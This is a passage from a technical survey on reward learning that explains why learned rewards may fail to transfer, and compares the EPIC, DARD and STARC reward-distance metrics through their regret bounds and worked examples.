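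Comparisons can distinguish rewards of 101 for landing in u and −99 for landing in v from rewards of 1 for both, because a person will strongly prefer u in the first case and have no preference in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every possible transition, provided that people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the comparisons cover all possible stretches. Even when these demanding conditions hold, comparisons provide no information about transitions that are impossible in training, and a new environment may make some of those possible.

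Redistribution alone can't hide errors in a reward that depends only on the state and action, but redistribution combined with shaping can cause a similar failure. Suppose action a in state s leads to u or v with equal chance, and the true reward is 0 for taking a and 0 for leaving u or v. Another action in s, b, ends the episode with a reward of 1. The learned reward is correct except that it gives −100 for leaving u and 100 for leaving v. In training these errors cancel on average, and the agent correctly chooses b. If a always leads to v in deployment, the agent chooses a and gets a true reward of 0, even though the learned reward doesn't depend on the next state.

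A more hopeful reply is that 101 and −99 would be a strange explanation for behaviour that 1 and 1 explains just as well. Skalse and Abate consider learning algorithms that favour simple rewards. If the true reward is probably simple too, the learned one may be close to it with high probability. This seems a reasonable hope, and it may be why learned rewards often transfer better than the theorem suggests. But it assumes that what people want is probably simple, and tests in the training environment can't confirm that.

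More varied data would also help. If engineers knew the action's expected reward both when v has a 50% chance and when it has a 60% chance, they would have two equations and could solve for both rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) develops an algorithm that chooses which of several environments an expert should demonstrate in next. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions. The worst regret across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. For other environments, the guarantee includes an added error that further demonstrations can't remove.

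*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a different approach to the same difficulty. Its method takes the target environment into account while learning the reward from the source environment. In the paper's example, drivers demonstrate on a test track for a car that will run in city streets. This helps if the engineers know where the agent will act, but it can't help if they know nothing about that environment.

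### When the algorithm assumes the wrong dynamics

So far we have assumed that the engineers know the dynamics of the training environment exactly. Inverse reinforcement learning needs this knowledge because an algorithm can't use an expert's action to infer what the expert wanted without some idea of where the action was likely to lead. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine what happens if the assumed dynamics are slightly wrong.

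A STARC metric measures the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards put all policies in the same order in a given environment. If the assumed and real dynamics differ at all, no guarantee of an error below 0.5 is possible. This holds whichever environment is used to measure the distance, including the one where the expert really acted. It applies to every model of the expert that redistribution leaves unchanged, which includes all of the usual ones.

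In a variation on the earlier example, an action has a true reward of −1 whether it leads to u or v, and the expert avoids it because the alternative is worth 0. The real chance of v is 51%, but the algorithm assumes 50%. It could then infer rewards of −201 for u and 199 for v, since these average −1 under its assumption and so explain the expert's choice. With the real probabilities they average 3, so an agent that optimises this reward will take the action the expert avoided, even in the same environment.

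A slightly wrong discount causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent can go from one state to another either directly or through a third state. Add 990 to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the second. At γ = 0.99 the changes cancel, because the second is discounted to 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. This is potential shaping, and it is harmless in every environment as long as the discount stays the same. At γ = 0.95 the second change counts for only 950, so the detour appears to be worth 40 more than it is. Skalse and Abate prove that an algorithm that assumes a slightly wrong discount also can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. This holds for every environment where actions affect what happens next.

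Some mistaken assumptions are harmless. For example, two of the usual models have a parameter for how random the expert's choices are, and an error in it only multiplies the learned reward by a positive number.

The theorems about dynamics and discounts concern the worst reward that fits the data, and an algorithm would need an odd bias to choose −201 and 199 over −1 and −1. Skalse and Abate also point out that the results might not apply to a smaller set of rewards, if the true reward is sure to be in it. They are not very optimistic about this. For a common model in which the expert chooses better actions more often, they show that recovering the exact order of policies still requires the wrong dynamics to have the same effect as a change in the expert's randomness. A small restriction on the rewards is unlikely to make that true.

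### Why a large distance doesn't prove that a reward is harmful

Gleave and colleagues show that a large distance doesn't guarantee bad performance either, so engineers can't use it to reject a reward without knowing the deployment environment. Their example is an environment that moves to a random state at every step whatever the agent does. All policies have the same expected return there, so the regret is zero even if the learned reward is the exact opposite of the true one.

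The example requires rewards that depend only on the states. When rewards depend on actions, some errors are harmful in every environment. If the true reward is 1 for pressing a left-hand button and 0 for pressing a right-hand one, and the learned reward is the reverse, the agent does as badly as possible everywhere, including in the random environment. But any distance that also counts differences between state rewards will be large for pairs of rewards that cause no regret in some environments, so no general rule can derive a minimum loss from a large distance.

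Random transitions are an extreme case, and a useful environment would give the agent some control. But a large error can also be harmless in an ordinary environment if the agent never has a reason to go near the states where it occurs. We therefore can't conclude from a large distance that a reward will do harm unless we know what the agent can do. STARC metrics can bound regret from below as well as from above because they are defined for a single environment.

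### When two rewards agree in every environment

A distance meant for all environments should be zero between two rewards that rank all policies the same way under every transition function. Nobody has yet fully described which pairs of rewards do this. Redistribution depends on the transition function, so the obvious guess is that only scaling and shaping preserve the ranking in every environment.

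The guess is wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate give a counterexample with two rewards that are zero except for one action in one state:

| Outcome of the action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays in the same state | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent moves to a particular other state | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose that in some environment the first outcome has probability p and the second has probability q. Each time the agent takes the action, it earns p + 0.5q on average under the first reward and 0.5p + q under the second. A policy's return under either reward is the corresponding average multiplied by the discounted number of times it takes the action. If p and q are both zero, every policy returns zero under both rewards. Otherwise both averages are positive, so both rewards favour policies that take the action more often. The two rewards therefore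 rank policies identically in every environment, although no combination of scaling and shaping turns one into the other.

This is consistent with the proof by Ng and colleagues that any added term other than shaping changes the best policy for some reward and some environment. The term here, which adds −0.5 to one outcome and 0.5 to the other, would change the best policy if it were added to some other reward.

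The example is also consistent with the theorem about lotteries. An environment fixes the odds of the two outcomes for every policy that takes the action in that state, so no agent can choose between a gamble that favours the first outcome and one that favours the second. In the all-or-nothing argument, different actions could give different odds of the same prizes because the reward depended only on the state the agent reached. Skalse and Abate prove that the obvious guess would be correct if agents could choose between all probability distributions over trajectories from the same starting state.

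The all-or-nothing argument therefore doesn't carry over directly to rewards on full transitions, because some rewards that appear different never cause any regret. A distance that ignores only scaling and shaping will count the two rewards in the table as different, which makes it stricter than necessary. This is safe for a guarantee, but such a distance doesn't measure exactly what matters across all environments. Researchers have made more progress on the reverse question of when two transition functions have the same optimal actions for every reward. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) answers it for rewards on states and actions.

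## EPIC: a bound for every environment and its price

A reward function assigns a number to each transition, so two reward functions can be compared without training an agent or knowing what its actions will do. Gleave and colleagues showed that such a comparison can still give an upper bound on regret. Their distance, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes shaping and scale, which never affect behaviour, and measures how much the two rewards differ in what remains. If the comparison covers every transition, a distance of zero means zero regret in every environment. For distances above zero, the bound multiplies the distance by a factor that can exceed a million even in a small environment.

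### Removing the shaping

Infinitely many rewards differ from a given reward R only by potential shaping. EPIC replaces them all with one standard version, the canonical reward. To calculate it, choose one distribution over states and another over actions. Let m(s) be the mean reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state both come from these distributions, and let m̄ be the average of m over states. The canonical reward is

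C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

This formula does not contain the transition function. The averages include transitions that are impossible in the training environment, because some of them may become possible in deployment.

The added terms are a form of shaping, so C(R) ranks all policies as R does. In their slides, Gleave and colleagues describe C(R) as the shaped version of R whose mean reward for leaving any state is zero. Only one version has this property, because further shaping by Φ would change the mean for leaving s by γ times the average of Φ, minus Φ(s). For γ below 1, that change is zero in every state only if Φ is zero everywhere. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same canonical reward.

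This example has two states, X and Y, with equal weight on both, γ = 0.9, and rewards that depend only on the current and next states. The shaping in the third column uses Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 10.

| Transition | R | R after shaping | Canonical reward of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| X to Y | 4 | 13 | 1.1 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 | 0.9 |
| Y to Y | 0 | −1 | −0.9 |

Before shaping, m(X) = 2, m(Y) = 0 and m̄ = 1, so the canonical reward for going from X to Y is 4 + 0 − 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. After shaping, m(X) = 6.5, m(Y) = −5.5 and m̄ = 0.5, so the canonical reward is again 13 − 4.95 − 6.5 − 0.45 = 1.1.

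### Removing the scale

EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and turns it into a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its correlations, so scale doesn't affect the distance. Each canonical reward can be pictured as an arrow. EPIC scales both arrows to length 1 and takes half the distance between their tips.

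Suppose a learned reward matches R in the table except that it gives 3 for staying in Y. The best policy under R goes back and forth and earns 4 on every second step. Under the learned reward, staying in Y is better, but it earns nothing under R. The correlation between the canonical rewards is 0.26 and the EPIC distance is 0.61.

Gleave and colleagues also tried two other ways of handling shaping. The first correlates the returns of whole episodes. Shaping changes an episode's return by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for all episodes only if they start in the same state. If they don't, a large potential on one starting state can dominate the returns under both rewards and push their correlation towards 1, however different the rewards are. The second method searches for the shaped and rescaled version of one reward that is closest to the other. In a task where the agent moves a point along a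 line, the search took 31 hours and estimated a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards. EPIC's estimate for equivalent rewards was below 0.001, and a rough version of EPIC ran in 17 seconds.

### Choosing the coverage distribution

The coverage distribution D supplies the weights for the correlation. If D and the distribution over states both leave out a state, the rewards there don't affect the distance. According to the slides, narrow coverage makes rewards look more alike than they are, and broad coverage makes them look less alike. Narrow coverage can miss the error in Mirage, the artificial reward that is wrong in a rarely visited place.

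The distributions used to compute m(s) also matter, because an error on one transition changes the means and, through them, the canonical rewards of other transitions. Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls the product of these distributions the canonicalization distribution. With 32 states and 4 actions, all equally weighted, and γ = 0.95, an error of 1 on one transition changes the added terms by at most 0.008. Concentrating the distributions on that transition would make the change much larger, which is a reason to spread them widely.

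The proof of EPIC's regret bound uses the formula with the arrows, but Skalse and colleagues point out that this formula is correct only if D matches the canonicalization distribution. Uniform distributions satisfy this condition, but a D made up of transitions recorded from a running agent usually doesn't.

### Path and Cliff

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the distance on a 3 × 3 grid. Under their Path reward, the agent's best route is along the middle row, and straying into the row on either side carries a penalty of 1. Their Cliff reward is the same, except that one of the outer rows is a cliff with a penalty of 4. If every move succeeds, the agent never strays, so both rewards have the same optimal policy, and someone comparing them by rollouts could wrongly conclude that they are equivalent.

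On a slippery floor, the agent may fall off the cliff. Suppose each step along a row has a chance p of slipping one row towards the cliff, and count only the immediate penalty. A step along the middle row then has an average penalty of p under Path and 4p under Cliff. A step along the safe outer row has an average penalty of 1 − p under both, since a slip from there lands in the middle. The safe row has the smaller penalty under Cliff once p exceeds 1/5, but under Path only once p exceeds 1/2, so between these values the better route depends on the reward.

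The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, even though the calculation didn't include a slippery floor. But a reward that is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere has a distance of zero from one whose values range from −4 to 3, because the second is a shaped and rescaled copy of the first.

### The regret bound

EPIC's main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. If d is the EPIC distance between the true reward R and the learned reward, then

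regret ≤ 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) × d.

1/(1 − γ) is the usual time horizon, and K is the coverage constant, the largest factor by which either optimal policy can over-visit any transition relative to D. ‖R‖ measures the typical size of the true rewards as a root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared reward under D. For rewards between −1 and 1, it is at most 1. If the squares were summed instead of averaged, it could reach 64 for a list of 4,096 such rewards.

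The proof first rescales both canonical rewards to a root mean square of 1, which leaves their optimal policies unchanged. The EPIC distance d is half the root-mean-square difference between the rescaled rewards. Their average absolute difference is never larger than their root-mean-square difference, so it is at most 2d.

The earlier bound for average errors, 2K/(1 − γ) times the average error, gives a regret of at most 4Kd/(1 − γ) in rescaled units. Converting to the original units multiplies this by ‖C(R)‖, which is at most 4‖R‖ because C(R) is a sum of four terms, each with a root mean square of at most ‖R‖. Multiplying the two factors of 4 gives the 16 in the theorem.

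#### A small environment

Take an environment with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, the size that Skalse and colleagues used for one set of experiments. It has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 conceivable transitions. With uniform coverage K can be as high as 4,096, and the horizon is 20 steps. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and ‖R‖ is close to 1, the theorem gives

regret ≤ 16 × 4,096 × 20 × d ≈ 1,310,000 × d.

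Returns in this environment lie between −20 and 20, so no agent can lose more than 40. The theorem gives a tighter bound only if d is below 40/1,310,000, or about 0.00003, which requires a correlation above 0.999999998 between the canonical rewards.

The bound is looser than it needs to be. The proof applies K to the average error, but applying it to the average squared error and then taking the square root replaces K with √K, or 64. When D matches the canonicalization distribution, ‖C(R)‖ is also at most 2‖R‖, because subtracting a mean never increases a root mean square. Together, these changes reduce the multiplier from 1,310,000 to about 10,000, so the bound becomes informative at distances below 0.004.

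No proof can make the bound much tighter for an unknown environment. Suppose that half the rewards for leaving each state are 1 and half are −1, and that the learned reward is wrong about one transition, giving 1 instead of −1. The EPIC distance is then about 0.016. In deployment, the agent starts where it can repeat this transition forever, and the best alternative earns 0.9 per step on average. The agent repeats the transition, earning −1 per step instead of 0.9, and loses 1.9 × 20 = 38 out of a possible 40.

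EPIC does better in typical environments than in the worst case. In the random environments of this size, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.778 between EPIC distance and regret. That makes EPIC useful for ranking learned rewards, but a correlation across many environments doesn't guarantee anything about the one where an agent will act.

#### Where the environment comes back in

Calculating d doesn't require the transition function, but K depends on which transitions the optimised policies will make. The next table shows how K affects the theorem's bound in the same small environment, again with uniform coverage.

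| At each step, the agent is equally likely to make any of | K | Theorem informative below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 transitions | 4 | 0.03 |
| 32 transitions | 128 | 0.001 |
| 1 transition | 4,096 | 0.00003 |

The first row is the best case for an ordinary optimal policy, which picks one action in each state and so can make at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 different transitions. In the last row, the agent settles into repeating one transition. Engineers who know nothing about the deployment environment have to assume the last row applies.

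Engineers could get a smaller K by concentrating D on the transitions that the optimised policies will make. But that requires knowing the environment and solving it under both rewards, which Gleave and colleagues note is often infeasible. They recommend that D cover all plausible transitions and leave out those that are very unlikely or impossible. This tightens the bound as long as the engineers are right about what is plausible. If an optimal policy makes a transition that D excludes, the theorem gives no bound.

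The calculation for Path and Cliff has this weakness. Its coverage distribution included every square and action, but only the next squares reached when moves succeed, so it gives probability zero to trying to go right and slipping down. The distance of 0.27 correctly shows that the two rewards differ, but the theorem does not provide a guarantee for the slippery floor. Uniform coverage of all transitions would make K finite, but the multiplier would be larger.

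For continuous environments, Gleave and colleagues also assume a limit on how fast rewards can change between nearby transitions. An optimal policy might follow a single path, and a smooth coverage distribution gives any such path probability zero. Without this limit, the rewards along the path could be completely wrong without affecting the distance. The limit ensures that an error on the path extends to nearby transitions. The continuous bound has an extra term for how far the policies' transitions lie from the coverage distribution. This term stays positive even when d is zero, but a separate proof shows that regret still tends to zero as d does if coverage is broad enough.

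#### When the true reward is unavailable

Calculating d requires the true reward, which engineers rarely have outside benchmarks. If the true reward is available but hard to consult often, they can use it once to build a stand-in. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.01 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.02 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.03 of the true one.

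When the true reward is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar rewards learned by different methods. They argue that a large group is more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at similar answers. But methods that learn from the same data can share the same mistakes, which weakens this evidence. A small distance between two learned rewards limits how differently they will make an agent perform, but both may be far from what people want.

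### Loss compared with what?

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC bounds the wrong kind of regret. The bound compares the loss with ‖R‖, the size of the reward function, when it should compare the loss with the gap between the best and worst returns available. (Adam Gleave, the lead author of the EPIC paper, is also an author of this criticism.)

These can be far apart. For example, an agent presses one of two buttons, and the left one earns 1. Whichever button it pressed, a fair coin then sends it to state u, where it earns M, or state v, where it loses M, and the episode ends. The learned reward matches the true rewards in u and v but assigns the 1 to the right button. The agent therefore presses the right button, and its relative regret is 1 because the choice of button is all it controls.

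| Coin payment M | EPIC distance | ‖R‖ | ‖R‖ × distance | Regret | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 4.7 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 47 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |

(These figures use uniform coverage of the three states and two actions, with γ = 0.9.)

As the coin rewards grow, the difference between the two reward functions becomes small relative to their size, and the EPIC distance shrinks towards zero. The agent still makes the worst possible choice, so no fixed multiple of the distance can bound relative regret.

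This explains how two seemingly conflicting theorems in *STARC* can both be true. The first, Theorem 3, extends EPIC's guarantee to agents that optimise imperfectly. Their loss is at most a constant times ‖R‖ times the EPIC distance, with the same constant in every environment. (Here ‖R‖ is calculated without averaging, which only changes the constant.) In the table, ‖R‖ grows as fast as the distance shrinks, so their product stays near 0.24 and the bound never falls below the actual loss of 1.

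Theorem 4 replaces ‖R‖ with the gap between the best and worst returns. In the example this gap is 1 however large M is, so it does not grow to offset the shrinking distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same failure is possible under any transition function. They take two opposite rewards, shrink both until they are tiny, and add large rewards that average out to zero under the given dynamics, as the coin payments do. In a deterministic environment, large rewards for impossible transitions have the same effect.

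In Theorem 4, the environment is fixed and the two rewards are picked so that the agent chooses badly, whereas the all-or-nothing argument fixed the rewards and varied the environment. Therefore, even an engineer who knows the deployment environment perfectly can't get a bound on relative regret from the EPIC distance alone.

Changing the details of EPIC would not help, because Skalse and colleagues prove both theorems for a class of distances that remove shaping and scale but ignore dynamics. These distances can differ in their canonical reward, their measure of size and how they compare the results. All of them bound the loss relative to the size of the reward, but none bounds relative regret.

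#### The case for absolute loss

The objection is convincing when the numbers in a reward function have no meaning beyond the choices they produce. If a designer added the coin payments for convenience, their size doesn't reflect how much the buttons matter, so a guarantee that depends on that size is of little use.

It is weaker when rewards are in fixed units such as pounds. Pressing the wrong button then costs £1 whether the coin toss is for £1 or £100. If the operator can afford to lose £1, absolute loss is the right quantity to bound. Relative regret could be misleading, because losing the only available penny would count as a complete failure.

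Skalse and colleagues also object that absolute regret depends on the reward's scale, but ‖R‖ does too, so EPIC's bound gives the same guarantee in pounds as in pence. Dividing both sides of the bound by ‖R‖/(1 − γ) limits the loss as a fraction of what an agent would earn by getting a reward of typical size at every step. Skalse and colleagues and EPIC therefore each have a measure that doesn't depend on scale, but they disagree about what to divide the loss by.

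To limit a loss in pounds using EPIC's ratio, the engineers need to know roughly how large the true rewards are. They can't get this from the learned reward, because two rewards at distance zero may differ in scale by any factor. They need a separate limit on the true reward. For example, if they knew that no single transition gains or loses more than £10, ‖R‖ would be at most 10.

In an unknown environment, a distance can bound only absolute loss, because the all-or-nothing argument rules out a useful limit on relative regret across all environments. This limitation applies to every distance, not just EPIC. In a known environment, a distance could do better by ignoring the coin payments, which average to zero under the transition probabilities whatever the agent does.

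## Measuring rewards in the environment where they will be used

The EPIC distance between two rewards does not depend on what the agent's actions do. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe and colleagues argue that this makes EPIC unreliable for learned rewards, because their values on impossible transitions are meaningless. They propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which mostly avoids such transitions. Skalse and colleagues used the dynamics for a different reason. They wanted a bound on relative regret, which required ignoring errors that cancel out in the agent's environment. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics ignore these errors. DARD and STARC both require knowledge of an environment, and a small distance is evidence about that environment only.

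### Rewards for impossible transitions

To remove shaping, EPIC averages the reward over pairs of states drawn independently. Often no action leads from one state to the other. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contains nothing like this, so the learned reward for it could be anything.

Impossible transitions can greatly outnumber possible ones. A 10 × 10 grid with four actions has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 conceivable transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that an agent moving one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. If EPIC weights all transitions equally, about 99% of its average comes from moves the agent can't make.

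Wulfe and colleagues accept that this lets EPIC allow for arbitrary changes in the dynamics, but they object that the learned reward values it averages are unreliable.

DARD takes next states from a model of the environment's transitions instead. It replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

E denotes an average and A is a random action. S′ is a state the model predicts after s, and S″ is a state it predicts after s′. DARD then correlates the two transformed rewards and turns the correlation into a distance between 0 and 1, as EPIC does.

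The extra terms remove any shaping. Suppose a reward includes the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). It then contributes the following to each part of the formula:

| Part of the formula | Contribution from shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S″) | γ²Φ(S″) − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S′) | −γΦ(S′) + Φ(s) |
| −γR(S′, A, S″) | −γ²Φ(S″) + γΦ(S′) |

The contributions add up to zero on average. But to make them cancel, the last part pairs S′ with a successor of s′, which the agent may be unable to reach from S′ in one step. Suppose a robot in a corridor can move one square left or right or stay where it is. For the move from square 50 to 51, S′ can be 49, 50 or 51 and S″ can be 50, 51 or 52. Three of these nine pairs (49 to 51, 49 to 52 and 50 to 52) are impossible in one step. Using real successors of S′ would avoid this, but then the γ²Φ terms would no longer cancel. The impossible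 moves are still short, so the learned reward is more likely to be sensible for them than for a jump across the whole corridor.

#### Errors in the transition model

Engineers may have to learn the transition model too. If two rewards differ only by shaping and scale, errors in this model don't affect the distance between them, because shaping and scale cancel under any model. For other pairs of rewards, errors in the model can make the distance too large or too small.

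Wulfe and colleagues warn that a learned model might never predict a collision, because collisions are rare in driving data. Two rewards that differ only in the values they assign to collisions could then have a DARD distance of zero, if the transitions used for the comparison also contain no collisions. Engineers could therefore conclude that a reward is safe when it assigns the wrong value to collisions.

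### DARD in two simulated environments

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal while avoiding other balls that move at random. This task is meant to resemble driving among other vehicles. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. For each of several rewards, they calculated the distance to the true reward, trained a policy and measured the policy's return under the true reward. They repeated this process five times.

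One of the rewards was a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. The researchers fitted another, a neural network, to the shaped reward using millions of recorded transitions. They trained a third on simulated comparisons between stretches of behaviour. The table gives the results of comparing the rewards on transitions from an agent acting at random.

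| Environment | Reward | DARD | EPIC | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Fitted directly | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Fitted directly | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Learned from comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

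In both environments, rewards with larger DARD distances had lower returns. EPIC gives large distances to rewards that produced good policies, and in Reacher it rates the worst reward as closer to the true reward than the directly fitted one. That ordering could be due to chance, since the gap of 0.017 is only about one and a half times its standard error. The corresponding gap for DARD is nearly five times its standard error.

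To check whether impossible transitions were responsible, the researchers also fitted a network to shuffled data that included the kinds of transitions EPIC uses. This network's EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls fell to 0.014, but the policy trained on it did no better than before, which is good evidence for their explanation.

The design favoured DARD in some ways. In Bouncing Balls, the researchers gave the networks input features that they expected to produce bad values on impossible transitions. They also lengthened the time steps in Reacher, because DARD subtracts the average reward of nearby transitions, which leaves mostly noise when those transitions have almost the same reward. In a maze task with short time steps, the distance between a learned reward and the true one was 0.195 under DARD and 0.015 under EPIC. Making the steps five times longer reduced the DARD distance to 0.016.

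A learned transition model gave almost the same distances in most cases. The exception was Reacher with expert transitions, where the distance for the fitted reward fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The model tended to overestimate how far the arm's tip would move from the target. This error made the learned reward look better than it was, because the reward is easier to predict away from the target's edge. On the project page for *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, the predicted and real positions of the arm overlap almost perfectly most of the time but separate during some fast movements.

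#### Which question the distances answer

In these tests, the agents learned and acted under the same dynamics. DARD likewise assumes that the dynamics will stay similar in deployment. Wulfe and colleagues consider this realistic for many physical settings, and it often is. For example, a robot arm obeys the same mechanics in the laboratory and the factory.

The reward with noise on impossible transitions has a DARD distance of zero, which is correct as long as those transitions remain impossible. If a new environment makes some of them possible, the agent will be optimising noise, and the EPIC distance of 0.642 in Bouncing Balls would have been a useful warning. The EPIC distance would be the same even if the dynamics were certain not to change, and the warning would then be a false alarm.

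### Why a small DARD distance guarantees nothing yet

In Reacher, two rewards have similar DARD distances, 0.050 and 0.064, but the policies trained on them earn returns of 82.3 and 32.8. DARD ranks the rewards correctly, but the small difference in distance doesn't reflect how much worse the second policy is. Engineers need a regret bound to draw conclusions from the size of a distance, and Skalse and colleagues point out that DARD doesn't have one.

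The proof for EPIC relies on the canonical reward being a shaped version of the original, so it doesn't carry over directly to DARD. DARD's transformed reward is generally not a shaped version, because its last term depends on s and s′ together, while a shaping term is always a function of s′ minus a function of s. This leaves it unclear whether the transformed reward ranks policies as the original does. Skalse and colleagues say that a bound might still exist, but until somebody proves one, we can't rule out a large regret when the DARD distance is small.

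They also show that DARD can be affected by differences that don't matter. Their example has three states that follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Both rewards are zero on the possible transitions. On the impossible ones, one reward gives 1 for the first action and the other gives 1 for the second. Every policy has zero return under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

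This counterexample depends on how the comparison weights transitions. Skalse and colleagues define DARD with independently drawn pairs of states, so the impossible transitions count directly. Wulfe and colleagues instead used transitions from a running agent in their experiments. With only transitions of that kind, both transformed rewards in the three-state example would be zero everywhere, so their correlation would be undefined.

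But the criticism still applies in a slightly larger environment. Suppose that one action in s leads to x and another leads to y, and that x and y lead to x′ and y′ respectively. When DARD transforms the reward for going from s to x, its last term includes the impossible move from y to x′. An error in the reward for that impossible move changes the transformed reward for the real move from s to x. Two rewards that agree on every possible transition can therefore have a positive distance, even if the comparison uses only those transitions.

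### How STARC metrics work

Skalse and colleagues define a class of distances computed in three steps. The first step canonicalises each reward, removing both shaping and next-state redistribution, whereas EPIC and DARD remove only shaping. The second divides each canonical reward by a measure of its size, so that scale makes no difference. The third measures how far apart the results are.

Their most practical canonical reward, which they call Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), is

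C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

The average is over the next states S′ that can follow action a in state s, weighted by their real probabilities. V(s) is the expected return from s for an agent that follows some fixed policy, such as acting at random, and earns the reward R. The result, called the advantage of the action, measures how much better it is to take action a once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow the policy from the start.

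Averaging over S′ removes the effect of redistribution, because redistribution does not change that average. The value terms remove the effect of shaping, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the changes to the reward and the value terms cancel.

VAL solves the problem that the coin payments caused for EPIC. In that example, an agent earns 1 for pressing the left button and then wins or loses M on a fair coin, and the learned reward assigns the 1 to the right button. The coin payments average zero, so M disappears from the canonical rewards. An agent pressing at random expects to earn 0.5 under either reward, so the true advantages are 0.5 for the left button and −0.5 for the right, and the learned ones are the reverse. Scaling both lists to length 1 and halving the distance between them gives 1 for every M, whereas the EPIC distance was only 0.005 for M = 100.

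The distance between two fixed rewards can vary greatly from one environment to another. The earlier action has a true reward of 1 and learned rewards of 101 for landing in u and −99 for landing in v. If the only alternative is worth 0, the STARC distance is 0 when v has a 50% chance. When v has a 51% chance, the agent prefers the alternative and the distance is 1. The distance jumps at 50.5% instead of rising gradually because two rewards can only agree or disagree about a single choice between two options.

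### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues set two standards for a distance d between a true reward R and a learned reward R̂. As before, J and Ĵ are the expected returns under R and R̂.

A distance is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁),

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d(R, R̂).

The left-hand side is the true return that an agent loses by switching from π₁ to π₂, when π₂ has at least as high a return as π₁ under the learned reward. Dividing this loss by the range of true returns gives the relative regret, which is therefore at most U times the distance. The same U has to work for all pairs of rewards.

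A distance is complete if a large value always means that some approved switch would be costly. There has to be a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one approved switch loses L × (max J − min J) × d(R, R̂) or more. (If all policies tie under both rewards, the distance must also be zero.)

The main theorems of the paper are that every STARC metric is sound and that every STARC metric is complete. Let w be the largest relative regret from any switch that the learned reward approves. Together the theorems give

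L × d ≤ w ≤ U × d.

The distance is therefore zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Any two sound and complete distances d₁ and d₂ must also agree up to constant factors, because L₁d₁ ≤ w ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and the same argument works with the two swapped. Skalse and colleagues conclude that we should not expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics. That is right for someone who wants to know only whether w is small in a given environment. But two STARC metrics can differ by a large factor, which matters to someone who needs to know whether the loss will be 1% or 50%.

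Completeness is about the worst switch, which an agent may never make. In the earlier example with the destinations A, B and C, the true rewards were 10, 1 and 0 and the learned rewards were 10, 1 and 2. A perfect optimiser goes to A and has no regret. A STARC metric still detects the error at C:

| Available destinations | STARC distance | Worst relative regret from an approved switch | Relative regret of the best policy under R̂ |
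|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The distances use VAL with random actions and are on a scale from 0 to 1.)

The harmful switch in the first row starts from a policy that goes to A one time in nine and otherwise to B. This policy earns 2 under both rewards. Switching to C still earns 2 under the learned reward but 0 under the true one. An agent that optimises imperfectly could make this switch, and a rollout of the optimal policy would never reveal this risk. But the distance of 0.10 is also a poor guide to how much worse the result is when A is missing.

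### The geometry of regret

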